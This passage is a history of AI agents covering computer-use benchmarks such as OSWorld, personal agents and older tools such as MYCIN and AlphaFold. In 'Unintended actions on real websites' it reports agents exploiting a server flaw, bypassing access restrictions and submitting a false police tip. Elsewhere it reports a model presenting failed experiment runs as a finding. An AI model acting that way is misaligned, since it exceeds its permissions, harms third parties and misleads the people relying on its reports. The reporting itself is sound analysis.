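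CoALA has a documented link to the older cognitive architectures, but it appeared after ReAct and Voyager and described them in retrospect, so it can't explain why people built them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* also treats CoALA as a direct descendant of those architectures, but attributes many other similarities to independent invention. The links among the newer projects are easier to trace. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, for example, worked on WebShop, ReAct, CoALA and SWE-agent.

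## Computer-use agents, 2024–2026

A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. World of Bits tried this in 2017 with agents that had almost no prior knowledge of websites. The agents of the 2020s were built on language models that could also interpret images, and Anthropic released the first public agent of this kind in October 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that he had been thinking about an AI that uses a computer since he started at the company in 2015 (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

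### From screenshot to click

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 369 tasks on a real computer desktop, which became the standard test for these agents. The agents run the same loop as earlier language-model agents, but with screenshots and clicks in place of text and typed commands. The model writes each action as a short piece of code, such as click(300, 540), which clicks the point 300 pixels from the left of the screen and 540 from the top. The model can then check the next screenshot to see whether the action worked.

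The cycle repeats until the model writes DONE, writes FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps. One of the tasks, which Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard gives as an example, is to turn on "Do Not Track" in the Chrome browser. With invented coordinates, the last few steps might be:

| The screenshot shows | The model writes |
|---|---|
| Chrome's privacy settings, with "Do Not Track" switched off | click(1210, 640), on the switch |
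| A box asking the user to confirm | click(1130, 720), on "Confirm" |
| The privacy settings, with "Do Not Track" switched on | DONE |

An agent that stopped after the first click would leave the setting unchanged. When the agent finishes, a script checks the computer's state, so any sequence of actions that produces the right result counts as a success.

Many programs also provide an accessibility tree, which was designed for screen readers and similar aids and describes the buttons, menus and boxes on the screen in text. It lists where each item is, so even a model that can't interpret images can work out where to click. The full tree can be enormous, so Xie and colleagues cut it down to a table of each visible item's name, text, position and size.

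In 2024, models did much better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone. The best score on OSWorld was 12.24%, from GPT-4 using only the tree, while the best score from screenshots alone was 5.8%. Models that used screenshots had trouble giving the exact position of what they needed to click. But some programs have no usable tree, and Xie and colleagues expected screenshots to work better in the long run. The highest-scoring systems of 2026 don't use the tree.

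### Training models to act

In earlier agents such as Voyager, the scaffold specified much of how the agent operated, including when to check its work and when to give up. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning on long tasks to train models to make more of these decisions themselves.

The model attempts a task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset afterwards. A script checks the result and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the average:

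*advantage = reward − average reward for the group*

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including its plans, checks and second tries, and everything it wrote in the failures less likely. Nobody has to label the steps that mattered. If checking a form before submitting it tends to help, it will appear more often in successes than in failures, and over many tasks the model will do it more often.

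If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This was the main obstacle for World of Bits. A language model that already encodes what a "Submit" button does will succeed occasionally, which is enough to start learning. According to Steel.dev, TheAGI Company trained an agent called OSAgent this way, partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines.

Scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test from July 2025, give some idea of how much moved from the scaffold into the model. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results by a company that builds web agents, includes two models both in a simple loop and in another developer's scaffold:

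| Model | Simple loop | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, tested July 2025) | 23.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, tested March and May 2026) | 72.1% | 81.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 in a simple loop did better than o3 with an elaborate scaffold. Scaffolds still helped both models, eliminating 43% of o3's failures and 34% of Sonnet 4.6's. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.6's scaffold could also run code.

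Models have also begun to manage some of their own memory. In long programming sessions, earlier OpenAI models relied on repeated summaries, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes an option that lets the model keep its own notes and search earlier parts of the session.

### Passing the human score

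People completed 72.36% of the original OSWorld tasks. They were mostly computer science students who could use ordinary software but hadn't seen these tasks or programs before, and the median task took them just under two minutes.

Anthropic's first computer-use agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14.9% from screenshots. This was about twice the next-best result of that kind, and it rose to 22% when the agent could take more steps. Scores then climbed quickly:

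| Date | System | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Original, 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 32.6% | Original, 50 steps |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified, 50 steps |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified, 100 steps |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Verified, 100 steps, best of ten attempts |
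| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified, 100 steps |

The date agents passed the human score depends on which results are counted. TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for OSAgent in October 2025. Agent S3 was the first on the official list to pass the human score, in December, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. With Opus 4.5 and one attempt, it averaged 66%. A scaffold that made a single attempt passed the human score in February 2026, and models in a simple loop did so in April. The scaffold Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest official score by August, at 90.2%.

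The human score is a low standard because it comes from students seeing the software for the first time, and someone who used it every day would surely do better. The students also did the original tasks, while the systems that exceeded their score mostly ran on the corrected ones.

**Scores on OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 are not directly comparable.** The first two differ in their tasks and in how the tests are run, and the third has new, much longer tasks and a different scoring system. Even two OSWorld-Verified scores may come from runs with different step limits or different permissions to run code.

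### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the best models were completing more than 80% of the OSWorld tasks, but that did not mean they could be trusted with 80% of an office job. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced the short tasks with 108 longer ones. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original benchmark.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the instructions, find receipts in an e-mail account, match them to bank records, recover the employee's details from an old report and enter everything in a clumsy reimbursement website. A new e-mail may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another language model.

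Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent gets partial credit for the ones it meets. An agent that enters most of the claim correctly but misses the new e-mail can therefore get a decent partial score without completing the task. These were some of the results in June 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
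| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

Including failed attempts, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed task and GPT-5.5 about $200. For work that takes a person an hour or two, this is not obviously cheaper than paying the person.

The agents could click and write code well enough, but they had trouble keeping track of a long task. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. None of the models in that part of the analysis completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

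The agents also caused harmful side effects. One published a software project with a secret access key still in it. Another detected that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

*OSWorld 2.0* shows that computer-use agents differ in how much they depend on the screen. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, files and direct requests to other software, and relatively little into clicking. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and clicking. Writing code is often faster, but an agent that does so could miss a condition that appears only on the page a human user would see.

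In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations. Astra's score measures something different from the 72.36% that people scored on the original OSWorld and the 72.6% that Agent S3 scored on OSWorld-Verified, which also differ from each other. Astra's score covers only the tasks that work without internet access and gives partial credit, so the share of tasks it finished completely was presumably lower.

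Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists a higher partial score of 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also from early September. But OpenAI says Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that model, so the lead over Astra may not be real.

A newer test gives agents a simulated nine-hour workday in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The best agents seem to be improving at long tasks, but the rest are far behind.

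### Dots, Muse and Gemini

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month.

Their main competitor is Meta's Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth, though some of those people may never use the agent much. In September, Forlini wrote that computer use by agents was still not a mainstream part of how most people worked on a computer.

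Google was more cautious with Gemini. In January 2026 it gave paying subscribers in the United States an agent in the desktop version of Chrome. The agent can work through a website by itself but is supposed to stop and ask before sensitive steps, such as buying something or posting on social media.

With Dots, the user makes one of the most important decisions at the start, by choosing which accounts to connect. An agent can't spend money from a bank account it can't access. Developers then have to decide which actions still need the user's permission. If the agent asks about everything, the user might as well do the task, and someone who has approved fifty harmless clicks may not read the next request.

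OpenAI says Astra, when working in OpenAI's Codex software, can ask a question and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits before making consequential decisions. OpenAI also uses an automated check, Auto-review, that can refuse an action. This resembles the gradual removal of human review that Karnofsky imagined in 2012.

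OpenAI tested the models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 22% of the time without Auto-review and 4.3% of the time with it. Astra's rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. Auto-review greatly reduced misbehaviour in Sol, the older model, but the change in training for Astra reduced it more. The rates for ordinary tasks should be lower, although an agent that performs thousands of tasks would still have many chances to do harm.

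### Unintended actions on real websites

Some of the trouble came from agents that were too determined to finish. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four things that Claude had done during tests and the company's own work:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
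- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

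In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police's website. The tip was caught as spam, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Reinforcement learning may have contributed to this kind of behaviour. If a script rewards the model for obtaining data and doesn't check how, the model gets the same reward for getting around a restriction as for finding a permitted route. It gets no reward for stopping to report that the data is off limits, unless the developers have planned for that answer. OSWorld's FAIL command was an early way of giving credit for such an answer, and it was the correct response to the 30 original tasks that were impossible.

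These incidents are also a reason to be careful with benchmark scores. After a failed attempt on OSWorld, researchers reset the virtual machine, but nobody can reset a police website after an agent makes a mistake on it.

### Work that still needs an editor

An agent that stays within its permissions may still produce unusable work. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested this by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's.

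Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test of ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, on the sort of chore that computer-use agents are meant for. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch asked it to copy an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the publishing site Substack. The agent transferred some of the article to Substack but made a mess of the footnotes. The researcher put the chance that an AI could do the whole task by the end of 2026 at 10%, even if it worked very slowly.

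In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

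In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, and presented the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. An error like this is worse than an obvious crash, because someone who hadn't watched the experiment might believe the result.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. The models often relied on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to check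 its own work.

The test is small, and Epoch's work is harder than a lot of office work. The test also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Results from freelance work suggest faster progress from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. For the other 84%, a client would still need a person to fix or redo the work.

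### Language models steering a humanoid

The same general-purpose models can also control a simulated humanoid robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them ten tasks to do with one. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Controlling a simulated robot is easier in some ways than controlling a physical one such as Shakey, since a fall can't break anything.

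## AI systems that stayed tools

Some AI systems did their job without taking any action, and a history that left them out would make the turn to agents look inevitable. MYCIN, R1 and AlphaFold gave people advice, plans and predictions, and their developers never turned them into agents. GitHub Copilot began in much the same way but became an agent within four years.

### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. They had first planned something closer to an agent, which, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, would have monitored the hospital's prescriptions and issued a warning when one looked inappropriate. But this meant linking three computers, and the program would have needed expert knowledge of antibiotics to assess the prescriptions. The team realised that a program with this knowledge could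 also advise doctors directly, if they typed in the patient's details themselves.

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge mainly as if-then rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives RULE037 as an example. In slightly simpler words:

- **If** the organism's identity is uncertain, it is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped and it grows in oxygen,
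- **then** there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which can run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Experts supplied these numbers as judgments of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. MYCIN multiplies a rule's factor by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. If the doctor is only 0.5 certain that the organism is rod-shaped, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two:

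*0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7*

The second rule removes half of the remaining doubt, so the total can never exceed 1.

Like STRIPS, MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could do so, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor. But its rules led to conclusions about a patient, whereas STRIPS's operators stood for actions a robot could take.

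In 1979 the team published a test of MYCIN's advice on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford and three less experienced people each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

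| Prescriber | Judged acceptable | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist, so the test doesn't show that it was better than every expert. The test also covered only ten cases, and someone else had already examined the patients and written up the findings. But it does show that MYCIN could choose antibiotics about as well as specialists. MYCIN was also fairly selective. The doctors who treated the patients had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

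MYCIN never entered routine use. Its developers planned to test it on the wards but never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge of infections in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. A consultation usually involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which another computer in the same building could have answered. Most doctors would rather phone a specialist. The machines that could run MYCIN were too expensive for a program that covered only meningitis and blood infections, and doctors at a teaching hospital may not have needed or wanted the help.

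Doctors using MYCIN would also still have had to follow its reasoning, because a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why it is appropriate may be legally negligent. The developers had expected this and made MYCIN display the rules behind its questions and conclusions. This made the advice easier to check but didn't make consultations quicker.

An agent version of MYCIN would have faced the same obstacles and some worse ones, since it would have needed permission to order tests and give drugs. MYCIN's design didn't suit an agent either, because it was designed to analyse one fixed set of data, with no new results arriving later. In practice, doctors often have to treat an infection before the laboratory has identified it, and then change the drugs when the results arrive. Ordering tests and giving drugs would have produced useful feedback, but MYCIN left doctors to respond to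 it.

Two later Stanford programs came slightly closer to observing patients, though neither treated them. VM monitored a patient's condition and offered advice only when needed. ONCOCIN let doctors enter their own treatment plan and interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

MYCIN is poor evidence that tools last, because doctors didn't use it. Expert-level advice wasn't enough to get it adopted, let alone to persuade doctors to let it make the decisions.

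### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON, went into routine use. Digital sold each VAX computer as a collection of components, typically about 90. Some combinations didn't work, and orders often left out something essential. Technical editors had to find these mistakes and write assembly instructions, which held up production. Digital had tried many times to automate the work with ordinary programs before it turned to John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University.

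McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes R1, which takes a customer's order, works out what to add or replace, and then draws diagrams of where the components go and how they connect. If an order includes a disk drive but not its controller, for example, R1 can add the controller and find a place for it.

Many AI programs of the time tried one solution after another until they found an acceptable one. McDermott (1980) contrasts this with R1's method, "Match", in which rules recognise the current situation and determine what to do next. The problem suited this method because R1 could usually decide on one part of the system without undoing the decision later. It therefore built a single acceptable configuration with very little trial and error.

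Digital's manufacturing organisation had used R1 regularly since January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with accuracy reaching 95 to 98%, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. At that accuracy, 1,600 to 4,000 of the 80,000 orders would contain a mistake. These mistakes were tolerable because people still had to assemble the computers, and a technician could notice a missing cable or a part that didn't fit.

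R1 had a kind of loop, since each rule changed its working memory and so affected which rule would apply next. But nothing outside the program changed. The order contained almost everything R1 needed, so the program didn't have to observe anything while it ran, and doing the assembly wouldn't have helped it design a better configuration.

Soar, which also came out of Carnegie Mellon, shared R1's core technology, but its best-known job was simulating pilots. This required it to respond to what other aircraft did, while R1 worked on VAX orders that didn't change during processing.

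R1's main weakness was maintenance, because its rules needed expensive rewriting to keep the system working.

### AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known successes before 2020 were agents that played games. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, a tool that uses deep learning to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

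Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain how the second version works:

1. AlphaFold takes the sequence, together with aligned sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together across these proteins, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.
2. A neural network builds up a description of how each pair of amino acids is related. It works on them in threes to keep the pairs consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
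3. A second part of the network places each amino acid in space and calculates the positions of the atoms, apart from hydrogen.
4. The network takes its own result as a new input and refines it several times.
5. AlphaFold returns the coordinates, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

In 2020 AlphaFold entered a blind test called CASP, in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold also worked well outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on a larger sample of 3,144 newer protein chains.

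Step 4 slightly resembles an agent loop, except that the network observes only its own output. Nothing AlphaFold does changes a protein's shape, so an action could improve its answer only by producing new information about the protein. The most informative action would be to determine the structure in a laboratory, but that would make the prediction unnecessary.

An agent could still improve AlphaFold's input. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) uses an agent to organise the aligned sequences in step 1, aiming to improve predictions for proteins that bind together. The agent helps prepare the input, but the predictor itself remains a tool.

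AlphaFold has come into wide use without becoming an agent. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, report that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used its free database, and that a separate server had made more than 8 million predictions on request. They also cite an independent analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. The predictions seem to have given people more to do in the laboratory. By late 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held over 260 million predictions, and its September update added thousands of pairs of viral proteins that bind together.

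DeepMind had people who knew how to build agents, but AlphaFold wasn't one. Jumper's co-authors include David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on AlphaGo and DQN, so experience with agents wasn't enough to make the next project an agent.

By August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, though the database and server remain available. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, was not surprised. He said DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and "they did it" (Randolph, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). Other groups are working on important problems that remain, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that a competing predictor, ESMFold2, has produced an even larger open collection of structures.

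But agents have started to use these predictors. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a group of language-model agents with roles such as lead researcher, immunologist and critic. They set up a procedure for redesigning nanobodies, small antibody fragments, to bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. One program suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted the resulting structures, and a third program refined them. This produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests showed that two standout designs had gained the ability to bind to the JN.1 variant.

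The agent's decision to use AlphaFold can also be simple. In *Federation Is Nearly Free, Reasoning Is Not* (2026), a language model has to work out what a protein does. Its instructions are to search first for known proteins with a similar sequence, and to call AlphaFold if there is no match or the best one is less than 70% identical.

In October 2026 the Protein Data Bank, the archive of experimental structures on which AlphaFold was trained, released a server that lets agents query its data directly. RCSB PDB's *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026) explains that a language model relying on memory may give outdated or invented details about a protein. The agent chooses what to look up but still depends on a tool or archive for the answer.

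### GitHub Copilot's conversion

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or a whole function. The programmer could press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing. Copilot couldn't run its suggestions, so it couldn't test whether they worked.

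GitHub Copilot was useful, and people were willing to pay for it, well before it could act. In an experiment by GitHub, programmers took an average of 1 hour and 11 minutes to write a simple web server with Copilot and 2 hours and 41 minutes without it. The task was small and self-contained, which probably exaggerated the benefit.

GitHub then gave it more of the work:

| First preview | What Copilot did | What was left to the programmer |
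|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Suggested the next lines of code | Accept or ignore each suggestion |
| 2023 | Answered questions about code in a chat | Decide what to use and test it |
| February 2025 | Edited several files, ran commands, read the errors and tried again ("agent mode") | Follow the work and approve commands |
| May 2025 | Took on a reported problem, worked on it in the background and submitted a change ("coding agent") | Review the finished change |

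The agent loop arrived in February 2025. By then SWE-agent had shown that language models fixed far more software problems when they could run code and respond to the results.

Programming was also unusually well suited to agents. A failed test gives quick and fairly specific feedback. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can undo a bad change, and many teams already had a colleague review each change before adding it to the project. GitHub's coding agent fit into this process by submitting a draft for someone to review, much as a new employee would.

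Copilot is the clearest example in this history of a successful tool becoming an agent, because it had paying users before the change. It still completes lines of code, and a programmer who knows exactly what to write may find that quicker than explaining the task to an agent.

### How much AI use is agentic

If programming were typical, most AI use would by now consist of delegated tasks. Whether it does depends on what one counts.

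In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. About 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something, such as an e-mail or code), and 11% were "expressing" (such as chat and play). Asking grew faster than doing over the study period, which ended in mid-2025. Most of the doing was also tool use, because a person still had to read the draft and send it.

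Anthropic's *Economic Index* uses a different division. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, and as augmented if the user works on it with Claude, learns something or asks for feedback. The most complete kind of delegation, which Anthropic calls "directive", rose from 27% of conversations at the start of 2025 to 39% in that September's report. Augmentation then recovered:

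| Conversations on Claude.ai | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57% | – |
| September 2025 report | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – |

The first figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) and the last from PPC Land. Anthropic mentions new product features, such as file creation, as part of the background to the November shift.

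These numbers don't measure agents very well. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automated, although Claude only returns text. And some of the most agentic work happens outside the chat website. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was moving to Anthropic's API, which other software uses to call the model, and that the coding agent Claude Code made up a growing share there. The roughly even split on Claude.ai could therefore persist even if people were delegating much more work overall.

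Anthropic found that automated use dominated API traffic in November 2025, as one would expect when programs send the requests. It had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) began to include Cowork, an agent for office tasks, alongside ordinary chat, and used a new classifier for what each conversation produced. These changes cover more of the relevant work but make comparisons with 2025 harder.

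A study of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, found a much stronger trend. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, analysed its traffic in 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens early in the year to more than half by the end. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so they aren't typical, and some were only asking questions about code. But coding agents use many tokens because they repeatedly send the model files, error messages and a record of earlier steps.

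Counting conversations can easily give the opposite impression from counting tokens. Suppose 95 out of 100 requests are questions that use 1,000 tokens each, and the other five are agent tasks that use 500,000 each. The agent tasks would then account for about 96% of the tokens.

A third measure is hours of work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees. Anthropic makes the agents and has reorganised its work around them, so this may be an early sign of what other companies will do, but it is little evidence of what they do now.

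The studies from 2025 and early 2026 suggest that ordinary users still mostly used chatbots for questions, advice and drafting, with no steady trend toward delegation. Agents' share of computing is growing much faster than their share of ordinary use. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse may lead ordinary users to delegate more, but none of these studies measures how much people use them.

### When tools last

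Four conditions seem to make a tool more likely to stay a tool:

| | MYCIN | R1 | AlphaFold | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is the product | Partly | Yes | Yes | No, users want working software |
| A person is legally responsible for the decision | Yes | No special rule | No special rule | Rarely |
| Errors are costly | Yes, a patient could die | Moderately | Usually only a wasted experiment | Often small and easy to undo |
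| Acting gives no useful feedback | No, patients respond to drugs | Mostly true | Yes | No, the code can be tested |

An answer is enough when people want it for its own sake or for many different purposes. One biologist may use a predicted structure to look for a drug and another to understand a mutation, so AlphaFold could not take a single next action that would be useful to both. Web search lasted as a tool for a similar reason. This condition and the lack of feedback depend on the task, so they could still hold if AI became much more capable.

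The other two conditions are less permanent. Laws can change, and errors become rarer as systems improve. Medicine already has some automatic treatment. In 2016 US regulators approved an insulin pump system that measures a patient's glucose and adjusts the background dose every few minutes, without waiting for a doctor. These dosing decisions have serious consequences, but they come up hundreds of times a day and the range of possible actions is narrow. By contrast, the kind of infection MYCIN dealt with leaves a doctor time to think.

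The risk of serious errors is a reason to build a tool rather than an agent only when a person has time to catch the errors. A self-driving car can kill someone, but a program that only suggested when to brake would do more harm than good if the driver took two seconds to read each suggestion.

Checking also takes effort. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A doctor or programmer with too much advice to check might start accepting it unread. The program would then effectively be choosing the actions, even though it was still nominally a tool.

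## What the cases share and where they differ

Between 1966 and 2026, people built agents around seven quite different sets of techniques. The table compares the seven cases by what the techniques originally did, what the builders added, who was in charge, how the agents performed against non-agents, and what survived.

| Case | Before the agent | What the builders added | Who set goals and approved actions | Against non-agent rivals | What survived |
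|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | Proved theorems and solved set problems | Camera, movement routines, PLANEX | People set goals but didn't approve each step | Nobody tested this | A* and STRIPS-style planning |
| Soar and TacAir-Soar | Solved puzzles, configured computers | Link to a simulator, rules from pilots | Officers gave briefings and orders | Needed far fewer human controllers | Soar itself |
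| BDI agents and OASIS | Explicit plans already controlled robots | Lasting intentions and rules for dropping them | In OASIS, a controller chose and pilots acted | Conventional programs did similar work, with no direct test | Programming languages such as AgentSpeak |
| Assistants of the 1990s | Predicted from past cases, made plans | Access to e-mail and internet commands | Users, who could let some agents act alone | Search engines won | Spam filters, recommendations, voice commands |
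| Deep reinforcement learning | Classified images, predicted Go moves | Rewards and a way to act | Developers set the reward | Few tools did the same job | Training methods, later used on language models |
| Language-model agents | Continued text and answered questions | A scaffold to run commands and return results | Users, with optional approval | Mixed in 2024, better since | The loop, in coding agents |
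| Computer-use agents | Interpreted text and images | Mouse, keyboard and training on whole tasks | Users, who usually approve sensitive steps | Few direct tests | Too early to say |

### The loop, recovery and lasting goals

All seven cases put a technique into a loop of observing and acting, because that was the condition for calling something an agent. They differ in whether the technique already worked as a tool before it was put in the loop. Theorem provers, Soar and language models clearly did. BDI agents fit this pattern less well, because SRI had used explicit plans to control a robot long before it developed PRS. DQN is a mixed case, because its network came from image classification but Q-learning had always been a method for choosing actions.

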